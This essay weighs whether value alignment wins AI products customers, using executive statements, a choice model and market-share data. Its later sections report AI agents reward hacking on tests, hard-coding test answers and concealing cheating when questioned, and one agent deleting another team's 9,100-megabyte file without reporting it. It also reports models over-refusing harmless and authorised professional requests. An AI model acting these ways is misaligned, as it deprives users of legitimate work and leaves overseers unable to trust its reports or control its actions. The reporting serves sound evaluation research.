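# Value alignment as a competitive advantage for AI products, and what market behaviour shows

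## The claim that values sell, and what it would take to show it

Value alignment, in a commercial AI product, is the match between how the product behaves and either the values its maker has stated or the values its users hold. A chatbot has the first kind if it admits what it does not know after its maker has promised honesty, and the second if it does what its user wants. Since about 2024, some business writers and some of the companies that build AI models have argued that alignment pays, because products that behave well by openly stated values will take customers from products that don't. If they are right, the market will push AI developers toward safer products without much help from the law; otherwise, that pressure has to come from somewhere else.

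Candelon, Abernethy, Evgeniou, Gupta and Lostanlen made an ambitious version of the claim in *Your AI products' values and behaviors could make or break your business*, a Fortune column from March 2024. They wrote that value alignment would significantly affect "market acceptance, eventually market share, and ultimately company survival". The column builds on their work in Harvard Business Review, where they published a companion article, *Bring Human Values to AI* (2024). Most of the column is advice to executives on choosing values, trading them off, collecting human feedback and preparing for surprises, but two of its examples bear on sales.

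One is GPT-4, which OpenAI marketed as 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to improper requests, such as requests for hate speech or malware. That figure measures the model's responses, so it can't show whether anyone chose GPT-4 for that reason. The other is DuckDuckGo, a search engine that serves the smaller group of people who care more about privacy than about the accuracy of the algorithm. This is the better example because privacy is plausibly why people choose the product. But a firm that serves a small segment shows only that a value can support a business, not that values win market share.

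Candelon and colleagues gave no sales figures or survey, and did not compare firms that aligned their products with firms that hadn't. Two of them worked for Boston Consulting Group, and a note under the column discloses that some of the companies mentioned were past or current clients. All this is ordinary for a business column, but it means that the claim is a forecast and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

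### The companies' version

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued forcefully that values sell. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly because they thought it put too little weight on safety. In 2024 one of them, Jack Clark, described the company's essential bet in *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile in TIME: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money".

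Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the longer case to Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, a Fortune profile with a section under the heading "Safety leads to sales". Amodei spoke of "synergies". Research on making a model keep to its instructions, or on why it produces a given output, also helps a company that wants to put the model to work. Selling to businesses, on this account, also spares Anthropic the pull of advertising, which rewards the makers of consumer apps for making them addictive. Kahn found a witness at Salesforce, the business software company. Nick Johnston, who leads its strategic technology partnerships, said that Salesforce's own customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it toward Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. (Salesforce is also an investor in Anthropic, as Perrigo noted.)

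Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also told students at Stanford's business school in 2026, "It's actually really good for business to be safe," according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). The transcript that Stanford published with an introduction by McDowell (2026) includes more of her reasoning and a qualification. She said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are risk averse and don't want a model that makes more things up, so "until pretty recently" safety and revenue did not conflict at all. The newer tension is about timing. Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos class of models from general release for fear that people would use them in cyberattacks, and she admitted that this was uncomfortable to tell customers who wanted them.

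Dario Amodei has also said nearly the opposite of "safety sells". In Perrigo's profile, which also reports Clark's bet, Amodei described a prisoner's dilemma in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. Anthropic had finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Perrigo judged that the delay had likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In February 2026, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic's safety work made its commercial pressure "even harder", as Fortune (2026) reported.

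In October 2026, answering criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei published a list of things Anthropic had done for safety that hurt its business. Constantin (2026) counted nine decisions in *I take responsibility*, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted much of the text in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on the blog thezvi. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and Amodei estimated that it lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result. Its safeguards against biological weapons also block enough legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and competitors sometimes win business by advertising looser ones. Mowshowitz accepted that the commercial losses were substantial, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left the company little choice.

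Anthropic has something to gain from telling customers that safety improves the product and from telling safety advocates that it requires sacrifice, so both claims are weak evidence without outside data. Both could still be true, because customers and advocates largely mean different things by "safety".

### The duller explanation

People may buy the model that does the job best, at a price they can accept, from a supplier they already deal with. Kahn's reporting supports this view more than its headline suggests. Claude was winning business customers, Kahn wrote, "largely because it performs better than rivals" at the tasks they care about, above all coding. The design company Figma picked Claude for one product because of the code it wrote, and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for others. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, used Claude for parts of its office software because Claude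 was better with spreadsheets and presentations. Amazon, which had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, built Claude into the world's largest cloud service, where many companies already kept their data. Price counted against Claude, because rival models were considerably cheaper. Rob Thomas of IBM said that a coding tool built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive.

Anthropic's executives reply that reliability results from the safety work, so a customer who buys for performance is partly buying alignment. Kate Jensen, who runs the company's Americas operation, summed this up as a question: "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" The argument may have considerable merit, but it also makes the claim that values sell very hard to disprove. If alignment covers everything that makes a model good at its job, then every sale of a good model counts as a sale on values,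 and the claim means only that better products sell better.

A harsher form of the opposing view treats the values themselves as advertising. In February 2026 Anthropic did release four commercials, one of them for the Super Bowl, to promote its promise to keep adverts out of Claude. *OpenAI's Sam Altman Criticizes Anthropic over Claude Advertising Campaign* (Roche, 2026) reports the objections of OpenAI's chief executive. Two months later Altman, who sells a competing product, went further and accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared this to a company announcing that it has built a bomb and was about to drop it on you, then offering to sell you a shelter for $100 million.

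Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the cynical view of why people warn about AI risk. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The heads of the AI companies were also giving their warnings before they had companies to promote. This seems to be good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show whether values sell, since a sincere belief can win or lose customers.

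Promoting a product's safety might well lose customers. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that a company which keeps talking about safety reminds people of danger. Airlines had learned this by the 1930s, when, according to the historian Richard Popp, they kept mountains, night flying and even maintenance work out of their adverts. The analogy shows that "we are the safe one" could be accurate and still be a poor pitch, though it is not data on AI buyers.

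### What a buyer might be reacting to

Much of the public argument treats different motives as one, though each needs separate evidence. A person who switches assistants and cites values may be reacting to the product's behaviour, if the old assistant flattered them, made things up or refused a reasonable request. They may be reacting to the company's conduct, meaning its contracts, lobbying or advertising, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Or they may be reacting to the company's reputation for being careful, which can rest on behaviour, conduct or very little. The Salesforce customers who "felt" that Claude was more secure were reporting a belief of this last kind. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks supported their belief, but a company's reputation and its benchmark results don't always match.

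The distinction between company conduct and product behaviour affects what a sales figure can prove. A jump in downloads after a political quarrel would be evidence that some people care about company conduct. It would be almost no evidence about whether product alignment sells, because the product might behave exactly as it did the week before. Some cases involve both. Keeping adverts out of a chatbot, for example, is a business decision that users also see in the product.

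A second distinction is who benefits from the alignment. When Claude follows instructions and avoids inventing facts, it benefits the person paying for it. When it refuses to help design a pathogen, it mostly benefits strangers, and an honest biologist whose query is blocked bears some of the burden. Economists call a benefit or harm to people other than the buyer and seller an external effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, where the victim is usually neither the customer nor the company. Markets supply alignment that benefits the buyer tolerably well, but there is no obvious reason for them to supply alignment that benefits others. This largely reconciles Daniela Amodei's remark, that no business wants a model that hallucinates more, with her brother's list of costly decisions,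 which are mostly protections for people outside the sale.

The two kinds overlap more for business customers than for individuals. A bank that puts a chatbot in front of the public will be held responsible for what the chatbot tells people, so it has a selfish reason to want a model that won't insult them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) turns this into a formal model, in which firms that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves. They are therefore willing to pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to charge the higher fee. This gives firms no incentive to pay for preventing harm that costs them nothing.

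### What people say and what they do

Evidence about buyers comes in two forms. Stated preference is what people say they want or would pay, in a survey or hypothetical choice. Revealed preference is what they show they want through actual choices, such as downloads, payments and cancellations.

What people say about AI and what they do can look very different. Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, while use kept climbing. People could still mean what they tell pollsters, because the poll asked about AI in general, and somebody who distrusts every assistant about equally still has to choose one or go without. To learn whether trust sells, we need to know whether people who trust one product more than another choose it more often when quality and price are equal.

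People give up nothing by saying in a survey that they care about safety, and most would rather sound as if they do. Researchers can reduce the problem with choice experiments, in which people pick between products that differ in several features at once, so that wanting more of one means giving up some of another. The answers are still hypothetical. Real choices are better evidence because people have to give something up, but each product comes as a bundle. A company that switches to Claude gets its coding ability, its price, its place in Amazon's cloud and its values all together, and the purchase doesn't show which of them decided it. A download doesn't show that someone left a rival either, since many people use several assistants (economists call this multihoming). The most useful cases are natural experiments, where an outside event changes one thing for one product and leaves the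 rest alone. They are rare, and in the AI market a new model tends to be released during them, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the event.

### The links in the chain

Values win market share only if alignment changes the product, buyers can see the change, they want it, they act on it, and the gain lasts. Some customers are lost at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a rival's customers can see the difference, half of those want it, and a fifth of those switch. The better-aligned product then gains one in twenty of the rival's customers. That could still be worth a lot of money, but it would be far from deciding whether a company survives.

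The argument that alignment makes a product different would fail if people could do the same tasks equally well using a model with or without the alignment work. It would fail more badly if they did better without that work, because alignment would then make the product less useful and the seller would have to make up for that elsewhere.

Of the conditions for values to sell, economists worry most about visibility. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) summarises the older literature on product safety: market forces give companies a reason to make safe products, but companies will invest too little in safety if consumers cannot find out how likely a failure is or how badly it would affect them. Some qualities, which economists call credence attributes, stay hidden even after long use. For example, a user can notice that an assistant is rude but can hardly notice that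 it would have refused to help a terrorist. The claim that values sell would fail on this condition if buyers in a side-by-side test could not tell which of two products keeps to its maker's stated values.

Choice experiments would count against the claim that people want better alignment if participants gave up neither money nor performance to get it, or if they paid for less of it, as some of the rivals' biology customers apparently do. Approval in an opinion poll would not outweigh that evidence.

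Many reports of consumer anger don't show that consumers acted on it. If an AI company did something its users said they hated, and its payments and active users kept to their earlier trend, the link between disapproval and action would have failed in that case. A rise in the better-behaved rival's numbers doesn't establish the link either, unless other causes, such as a new model, price cut or distribution deal, can be ruled out. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and raised only the possibility that a damaged reputation could hurt a careless company in the long run.

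The last link would break if customers drifted back within a few weeks or if rivals copied whatever had attracted them. A competitive differentiator has to vary between products, matter to buyers, and be hard to copy cheaply. Jensen said that a model doing what it is asked "shouldn't really be a massive enterprise differentiator", though it was one in late 2025, in effect predicting that the advantage will shrink as others catch up. Dario Amodei says Anthropic wants competitors to adopt the same protections, which is the point of the "race to the top". Perrigo reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish policies similar to Anthropic's pledge to withhold models it could not yet make safe. If the race works completely, every product will have the protections and no company will gain market share from them. Candelon and colleagues would then be wrong about the competitive advantage,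 though the public would still be better off.

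## How values could change a buyer's choice and a product's market share

A buyer who can see that one assistant behaves better, and who wants that, still has to weigh it against other differences between the products. A rival may write better code, cost less or already be on the buyer's phone. Economists can use a standard model of such choices to estimate how some buyers' concern for values affects market share.

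### A model of choice

Take one buyer, and express every feature of an assistant in dollars a month. Let *C* be what the product's capability is worth to that buyer, *H* what its convenience is worth, and *A* what its values are worth, meaning here how closely the product keeps to the values its maker has stated. Let *p* be the price. The product's appeal, *V*, is then

*V* = *b* × (*C* + *H* + *A* − *p*)

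where *b*, the price coefficient, converts dollars into units of appeal. Nobody could predict a purchase exactly from this, because people also have habits and tastes that no one has measured. The logit model treats these as a random amount added to each product's appeal (drawn from a skewed bell curve, the type I extreme value distribution, which keeps the algebra simple). The probability *P*₁ that the buyer picks product 1 over product 2 is then

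*P*₁ = exp(*V*₁) / [exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂)]

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two products' appeals and exp(*V*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *V*. Every further product adds a term to the bottom line. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which models competition between AI suppliers and the firms that build on them, uses the same formula with an extra 1 at the bottom for people who buy nothing.

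Two identical assistants would split the market evenly. If *b* is 0.2 per dollar and one of them cut its price by a dollar a month, its share would rise to about 55%.

Suppose the two assistants cost the same and differ only in how well they align with stated values. One user in five would pay $5 a month more for the better-aligned one, and the rest don't care. For the users who care, its appeal is higher by 0.2 per dollar × $5 = 1, so 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%, of them choose it. The others split evenly. The better-aligned product's market share is therefore 20% × 73% + 80% × 50%, or about 55%.

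Then the rival releases a better model, and every user values the improvement at $5 a month. The two advantages cancel out for the committed users, who split evenly between the two products. Among everyone else, the aligned product keeps 1 / 3.718, or 27%. Its overall share falls to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 27%, about 32%.

Alignment added just under five points of market share in both cases, raising it from 50% to 55% in the even contest and from 27% to 32% when the rival had an improvement that everybody wanted. In the second case, the gain was too small to offset that improvement. Alignment was worth $5 a month to a fifth of users, which averages $1 across all users. The rival could therefore have cancelled the original advantage with an improvement worth about $1 a month to each user, or a price cut of the same size.

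The number of committed buyers also matters more than how strongly they feel. If the same 20% valued alignment at $10 instead of $5, the aligned product's share in the even contest would rise from 55% to 58%. Doubling the group to 40%, still at $5, would raise it to 59%. The 20% can't lift the share above 60%, because even if they all chose the aligned product, the other buyers would still split evenly. Against the better model, a 20% group that would never leave would hold the aligned product's share at just over 40%, and a company could do very well with that share.

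The value of 0.2 for *b* is only an illustration, and the results depend on it. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter (a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models), found that price alone explains little about which models people use. It also predicts that buyers will become more sensitive to price as models converge in quality. If *b* doubled to 0.4, the aligned product would win 58% of buyers against an evenly matched rival but only about 20% against the better model. But convergence would also help the aligned product by making it harder for a rival to gain a $5 capability lead.

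### Qualities everyone wants and values that divide

Economists separate two ways in which products can differ. Under vertical differentiation, everyone would choose the same product if prices were equal. Under horizontal differentiation, buyers would still choose differently, as they do between tea and coffee. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risk of AI agents colluding over prices, includes both in its logit formula. Each product has a quality *a* that all buyers see alike, and *μ* measures how much personal taste drives their choices. This formula divides by *μ* where the formula above multiplies by *b*, so a price coefficient of 0.2 per dollar corresponds to a *μ* of $5. The committed users' $5 is therefore fairly modest, about the size of the ordinary differences in taste that lead people to pick one assistant over another for reasons an analyst can't observe.

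Alignment includes both vertical and horizontal differences. Nearly every user would prefer an assistant that doesn't invent facts, so that kind of honesty is close to vertical. Users disagree about how readily an assistant should discuss drugs and whether it should volunteer moral advice, so those differences are horizontal. The worked example falls between the two, since some users wanted the feature and the others were indifferent. If another 20% of users disliked it enough to pay $5 a month to avoid it, the losses would cancel the gains and the aligned product's share would return to 50%. The effect of advertising "values" on sales therefore depends a good deal on which values the company means.

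*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found signs of both kinds of differentiation in OpenRouter data. New models gained users quickly and their usage settled within weeks, and many apps used several models at once. Releases differed a lot in whether they drew new users or took them from competing models. This difference counts against the simple logit model, in which a new product takes customers from all the others in proportion to their market share. Buyers who care about privacy, for example, probably compare only the two or three products known for it. A better-aligned newcomer might then take customers mostly from other well-behaved products and put little pressure on careless ones to improve.

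### Benefits that buyers leave out

The *A* in the model includes only what the buyer would pay for. Suppose that a safeguard against biological misuse costs each user $4 a month in blocked or slower work, and provides extra safety worth $1 to that user and $10 to everyone else combined. Society gains a net $7 from each subscription, but the buyer loses $3. With a price coefficient of 0.2, the product with the safeguard gets only 35% of the market against an otherwise identical product without it.

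Some buyers would count the benefit to strangers. To prefer the safer product in this example, a buyer would have to value a dollar of benefit to others at 30 cents or more of their own money. Even a generous buyer has a reason to hold back, because a terrorist refused by one assistant can try another. The safeguard may do little unless most makers adopt it, and one person's subscription won't make that happen. Someone could sensibly vote for a law requiring the safeguard in every assistant and still decline to pay for it on their own. Public support for AI rules is therefore a poor guide to what people will pay for in a product.

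Legal liability changes the calculation for a business such as a bank with a public chatbot, because the business then has to pay part of the $10 itself.

### Switching costs, defaults and using several assistants

The worked example also assumed that no one already has an assistant, but most users do. If everyone used the rival, and switching were a nuisance equivalent to $10 a month, an equally capable aligned product would attract 27% of the committed users and 12% of the others. Its values would add three percentage points to its share, compared with nearly five when switching was no trouble.

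Much of the nuisance of switching comes from what the old assistant has stored about its user. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a user who leaves after years of conversation has to teach a new assistant their preferences from scratch, and that the loss is emotional as well as practical when the history is intimate. A right to transfer that data would weaken the effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects AI agents to take over the work of switching, so that lock-in would survive mainly where users cannot export their history. Lock-in slows users' moves to an aligned product, but it would also help that product keep the users it had won over.

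It is hard to judge how strong the barriers to switching are now. Someone who uses one assistant for everything may have found the best one for them, or may be stuck with it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) tries to separate these cases by measuring which tasks people send to more than one platform, since having tried a second one proves little. Sensor Tower, a firm that sells data on app use, put ChatGPT's retention rate at 86% and Claude's at 73.7% in May 2026, according to Mint's *AI app market shift?*. Plenty of people were evidently free to leave, though some who lapse from a free app will come back later.

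Defaults influence even people who never compare products. Google has built its assistant, Gemini, into Android phones, Gmail and Search, and Gemini's monthly users rose from 285 million to 662 million in the year to May 2026. Seema Shah of Sensor Tower said in Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* that the Android integration had "likely contributed meaningfully" to this growth. About 81% of Gemini's users were on Android, compared with 70% of ChatGPT's and 61% of Claude's. But Gemini also ranked second in the world for assistant downloads on iPhones between January and May, without that advantage, so defaults are only part of the explanation. People can also have an assistant installed by default without using it regularly. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues report in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* that only 17% of Gemini's monthly mobile users opened it on an average day in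 December 2025, compared with 43.5% for ChatGPT.

Multihoming, the use of several assistants at once, lets users act on their values sooner but makes them less likely to switch completely. A user who dislikes something OpenAI has done can install Claude the same evening and keep ChatGPT for everything it does better. Downloads can then jump while use barely changes. Multihoming is common. In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, the shares of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%, although only about half of adults use any. The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market* reports, using January data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), that about 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also used Gemini in the same week.

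Only 13% of people who paid for one AI product also paid for another, according to 赵 in *a16z深度报告*, a Chinese account of a16z's later research. So a consumer who starts paying for an assistant has probably either cancelled a subscription to another or never had one.

Businesses behave more like the free users. *The Decoder* also cites an a16z survey of 100 chief information officers, in which 81% of the companies used three or more model families. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that only 11% of enterprise teams changed their provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. It concludes that companies rarely replace one AI lab with another and usually add a second. A company could therefore adopt a safer model without dropping its current provider.

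### Several market shares for one market

A claim that values have raised or lowered a product's market share needs to specify how that share is measured, because five counts from 2026 range from 46% to 81% for ChatGPT and from 4% to 20% for Claude.

In June, Sensor Tower (2026) published a measure that counts each product's unique users across its app and website, and Business Standard reported the shares for May. Sensor Tower's third-quarter app figures leave out the web. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) covers only visits through a web browser, as estimated by the data firm Similarweb. The marketing agency Graphite combined Similarweb's data on web visits and app sessions for six assistants. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) describes the method, and the Russian report *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика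 ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) gives the split by product. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, written for a16z, Moore (2026) compared paid subscriptions using spending data from YipitData.

| Source | Period | What it counts | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower, in Business Standard | May 2026 | Monthly users, app and web | 46.4% | 10.3% |
| Sensor Tower, apps only | July–September 2026 | Mobile apps, without the web | over 60% | about 4% |
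| Similarweb, in Infobae | September 2026 | Browser visits worldwide | 56.4% | 9.6% |
| Graphite, in *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* | July–September 2026 | Web visits plus mobile app sessions, six assistants | 81.4% | 6.8% |
| Moore | August 2026 | US personal paid subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | about 60% | about 20% |

The last row is arithmetic from Moore's finding that ChatGPT had three times as many US paid subscribers as either rival.

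Most of the spread comes from whether a source counts people or sessions. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts as one user but about 300 sessions a month. ChatGPT's users also spend more time on it than Claude's users spend on Claude, about 215 minutes a month each against 120, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). Most of ChatGPT's activity is also on phones. Only about 6 billion of its 61 billion sessions in September were browser visits, so adding apps to Similarweb's web data raises its share from 56% to 81%.

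Claude's audience is largely on the web. In August ChatGPT had 14 times as many monthly mobile users as Claude and 2.5 times as many as Gemini, by Moore's count from Sensor Tower data. Among those three, that would give ChatGPT 68% and Claude 5%, which fits the third-quarter app figures once other assistants are included. The 14-to-1 ratio also suggests that Claude had roughly 70 or 80 million mobile users, compared with the 245 million users Sensor Tower had counted across app and web in May.

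Estimates of market share can vary this much with the choice of measure, even when the data firm and month are the same. For December 2025, Cohen and colleagues used Sensor Tower's figures for daily mobile users of seven assistants and got shares of 78.5% for ChatGPT and about 0.5% for Claude. Sensor Tower's own count of monthly users on app and web gave 52.8% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude.

Multihoming also distorts the counts of people, which makes a falling share weak evidence that customers have left. Sensor Tower's user numbers for May match its percentages only if the total is the sum of every product's users, so somebody who uses two assistants counts twice. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 50 of them add Claude, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67% even though nobody has left. Growth in the whole market can have a similar effect. Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's share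 of daily mobile users fell from 89% to about 79% between May 2023 and December 2025, while the number of those users more than tripled.

Claude looks stronger in the subscription figures than in other measures, partly because they cover only the United States, where it does better than elsewhere. According to a16z, ChatGPT had eight times as many US paid subscribers as Claude in January and three times as many by August. 赵 reports that only 4.5% of US consumers had a personal subscription to any of the three products in August, up from 2.1% a year earlier.

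All these figures are estimates from panels and samples. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* explains that Graphite's figures exclude desktop apps because reliable data isn't available. This omission probably matters more for Claude, which many people use for work at a computer. The article also notes that Graphite sells services to companies that want to be found through search engines and AI.

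Of these figures, Sensor Tower's monthly users best measure how many people a product reaches, and Graphite's sessions best measure which assistant people rely on through the day. Subscriptions are the most informative test of whether values win customers, because subscribers spend money and usually pay for only one product. But subscription figures exclude free users who moved from ChatGPT to Claude on principle, and most users of either product don't pay.

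## When alignment makes a product better, and when it makes it worse

The choice model above has separate terms for a product's values and its capability, but much of what AI developers call alignment is hard to separate from capability. A company that buys a coding agent wants working code, and an agent that fakes its test results delivers less of it, however clever the agent is. The best argument that alignment pays is that buyers have selfish reasons to want a model that follows instructions, tells the truth and does the work it reports having done.

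The argument is testable if alignment means only how a model uses its abilities, and not everything that makes it good. An aligned model should then beat an unaligned model of equal ability, and perhaps one of greater ability.

### A small model against a large one

OpenAI ran the classic test before it released ChatGPT. Its language model GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so a user who typed a question might get back a list of further questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to do what people asked. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict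 which answers people would prefer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to adjust InstructGPT toward answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where answers should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's training lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction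 training into the last step.

The raters weren't spending their own money, but the gap is so large that it's hard to doubt customers would have agreed. The result can't show an advantage over today's rivals, though, because hardly anyone now sells the losing kind of model as an assistant. Every leading assistant has had some training of this sort, so basic instruction-following no longer sets one apart.

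Honesty is a harder case, because buyers don't all want the same amount of caution. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made up more answers. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* adds that Claude's accuracy was low when it answered despite being unsure. A user who can easily check an answer might prefer a guess to no answer, but a lawyer who can't check it before a deadline is probably better off with no answer.

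### Agents that cheat

Products differ more clearly when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. An agent can sometimes pass the check on its work without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a group that evaluates AI models, described systems that exploited bugs in scoring code for impossibly high scores. When asked, the same systems disavowed such strategies and recognized that users didn't want them, so the problem was not a lack of ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a compatible conclusion in July 2026, after every model it examined had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes its finding that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially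 shape cheating, "and not just raw capability".

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test runs agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how it will behave.

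In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers store files they will need again. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. In a real company, the buyer would have paid for the run, then paid again for the time people spent working out where the file had gone and rebuilding it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how some agents also hard-code the answers to the automated tests that check their code. That can do more lasting damage, because the buyer relied on those tests to find bugs.

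Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 jobs a month that offer the same chances to cheat as the scenarios, and each cheat costs $200 to find and repair. Cheating would cost the firm $1,600 a month with GPT-6.2 Astra, $8,200 with Fable, $16,000 with Neon and just over $100,000 with Grok. The firm might therefore pay about $100 a job more for Astra than for Grok. But a buyer won't pay more for an honest agent than it would cost to supervise a dishonest one. If an engineer could check every job for $20 and catch each cheat before it did any harm, Astra's advantage over Grok would shrink to about $18 a job, which is the $20 check minus the $1.60 a job that Astra's cheating would cost.

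Supervision is expensive partly because asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI questioned models that had tried to cheat, they did not always admit it, and in fewer than half of cases did they call it wrong. Telling a model to do its own work can sometimes be effective, Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, but MIRI notes that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

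Ordinary jobs probably offer fewer chances to misbehave than scenarios built to contain them, so the effect should be smaller in practice. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's reply that agents meet such chances "many times a day in ordinary work".

The large gaps are more reliable than the exact ranking. Gray Swan (2026) said when it announced the tracker that it pays for its public tests itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI labs. On CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's own test, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Gray Swan's figure for the same Claude model was 4.1%. Muse Spark 1.3 came second on CheatBench at 39%, so any OpenAI model in that test did far worse than OpenAI's best model did on Gray Swan's.

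OpenAI's safety report also gives reason to treat the 0.8% figure with caution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the report's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, so a test may understate how often it cheats outside tests.

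### Refusing harmless requests

Making a product behave as intended also takes time and money and reduces the product's usefulness. This is often called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. A developer has no reason to release an unaligned system if there is no tax, while the maximum tax means that aligning a system destroys all its performance. Real products fall in between. Anthropic's customers had to wait when the company held back its Mythos models, but most users experience the tax when a product refuses a request.

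Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. A model trained more strongly to refuse violent requests may refuse this one too, because the wording is similar.

To measure over-refusal, researchers send a model harmless prompts that look harmful and count the refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the two best-known collections: XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) draws on both. A classifier labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share with either refusal label. A model that answered every request, including how to build a bomb, would get a perfect score.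 Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025) therefore pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports a risk score alongside the over-refusal score.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six current models on prompts from ten public collections, including 5,914 harmless prompts. It found the classic over-refusal collections close to saturated, meaning that the models answered nearly all of the harmless prompts in them. The programmer asking about the Python process should now get an answer.

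Specialists still have trouble with refusals because their ordinary work involves dangerous subjects. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models that an office can run on its own computers refused more when the prompt invoked legal authority. It also cites a cybersecurity study in which stating explicit authorisation made refusals more likely, the opposite of what honest professionals would expect.

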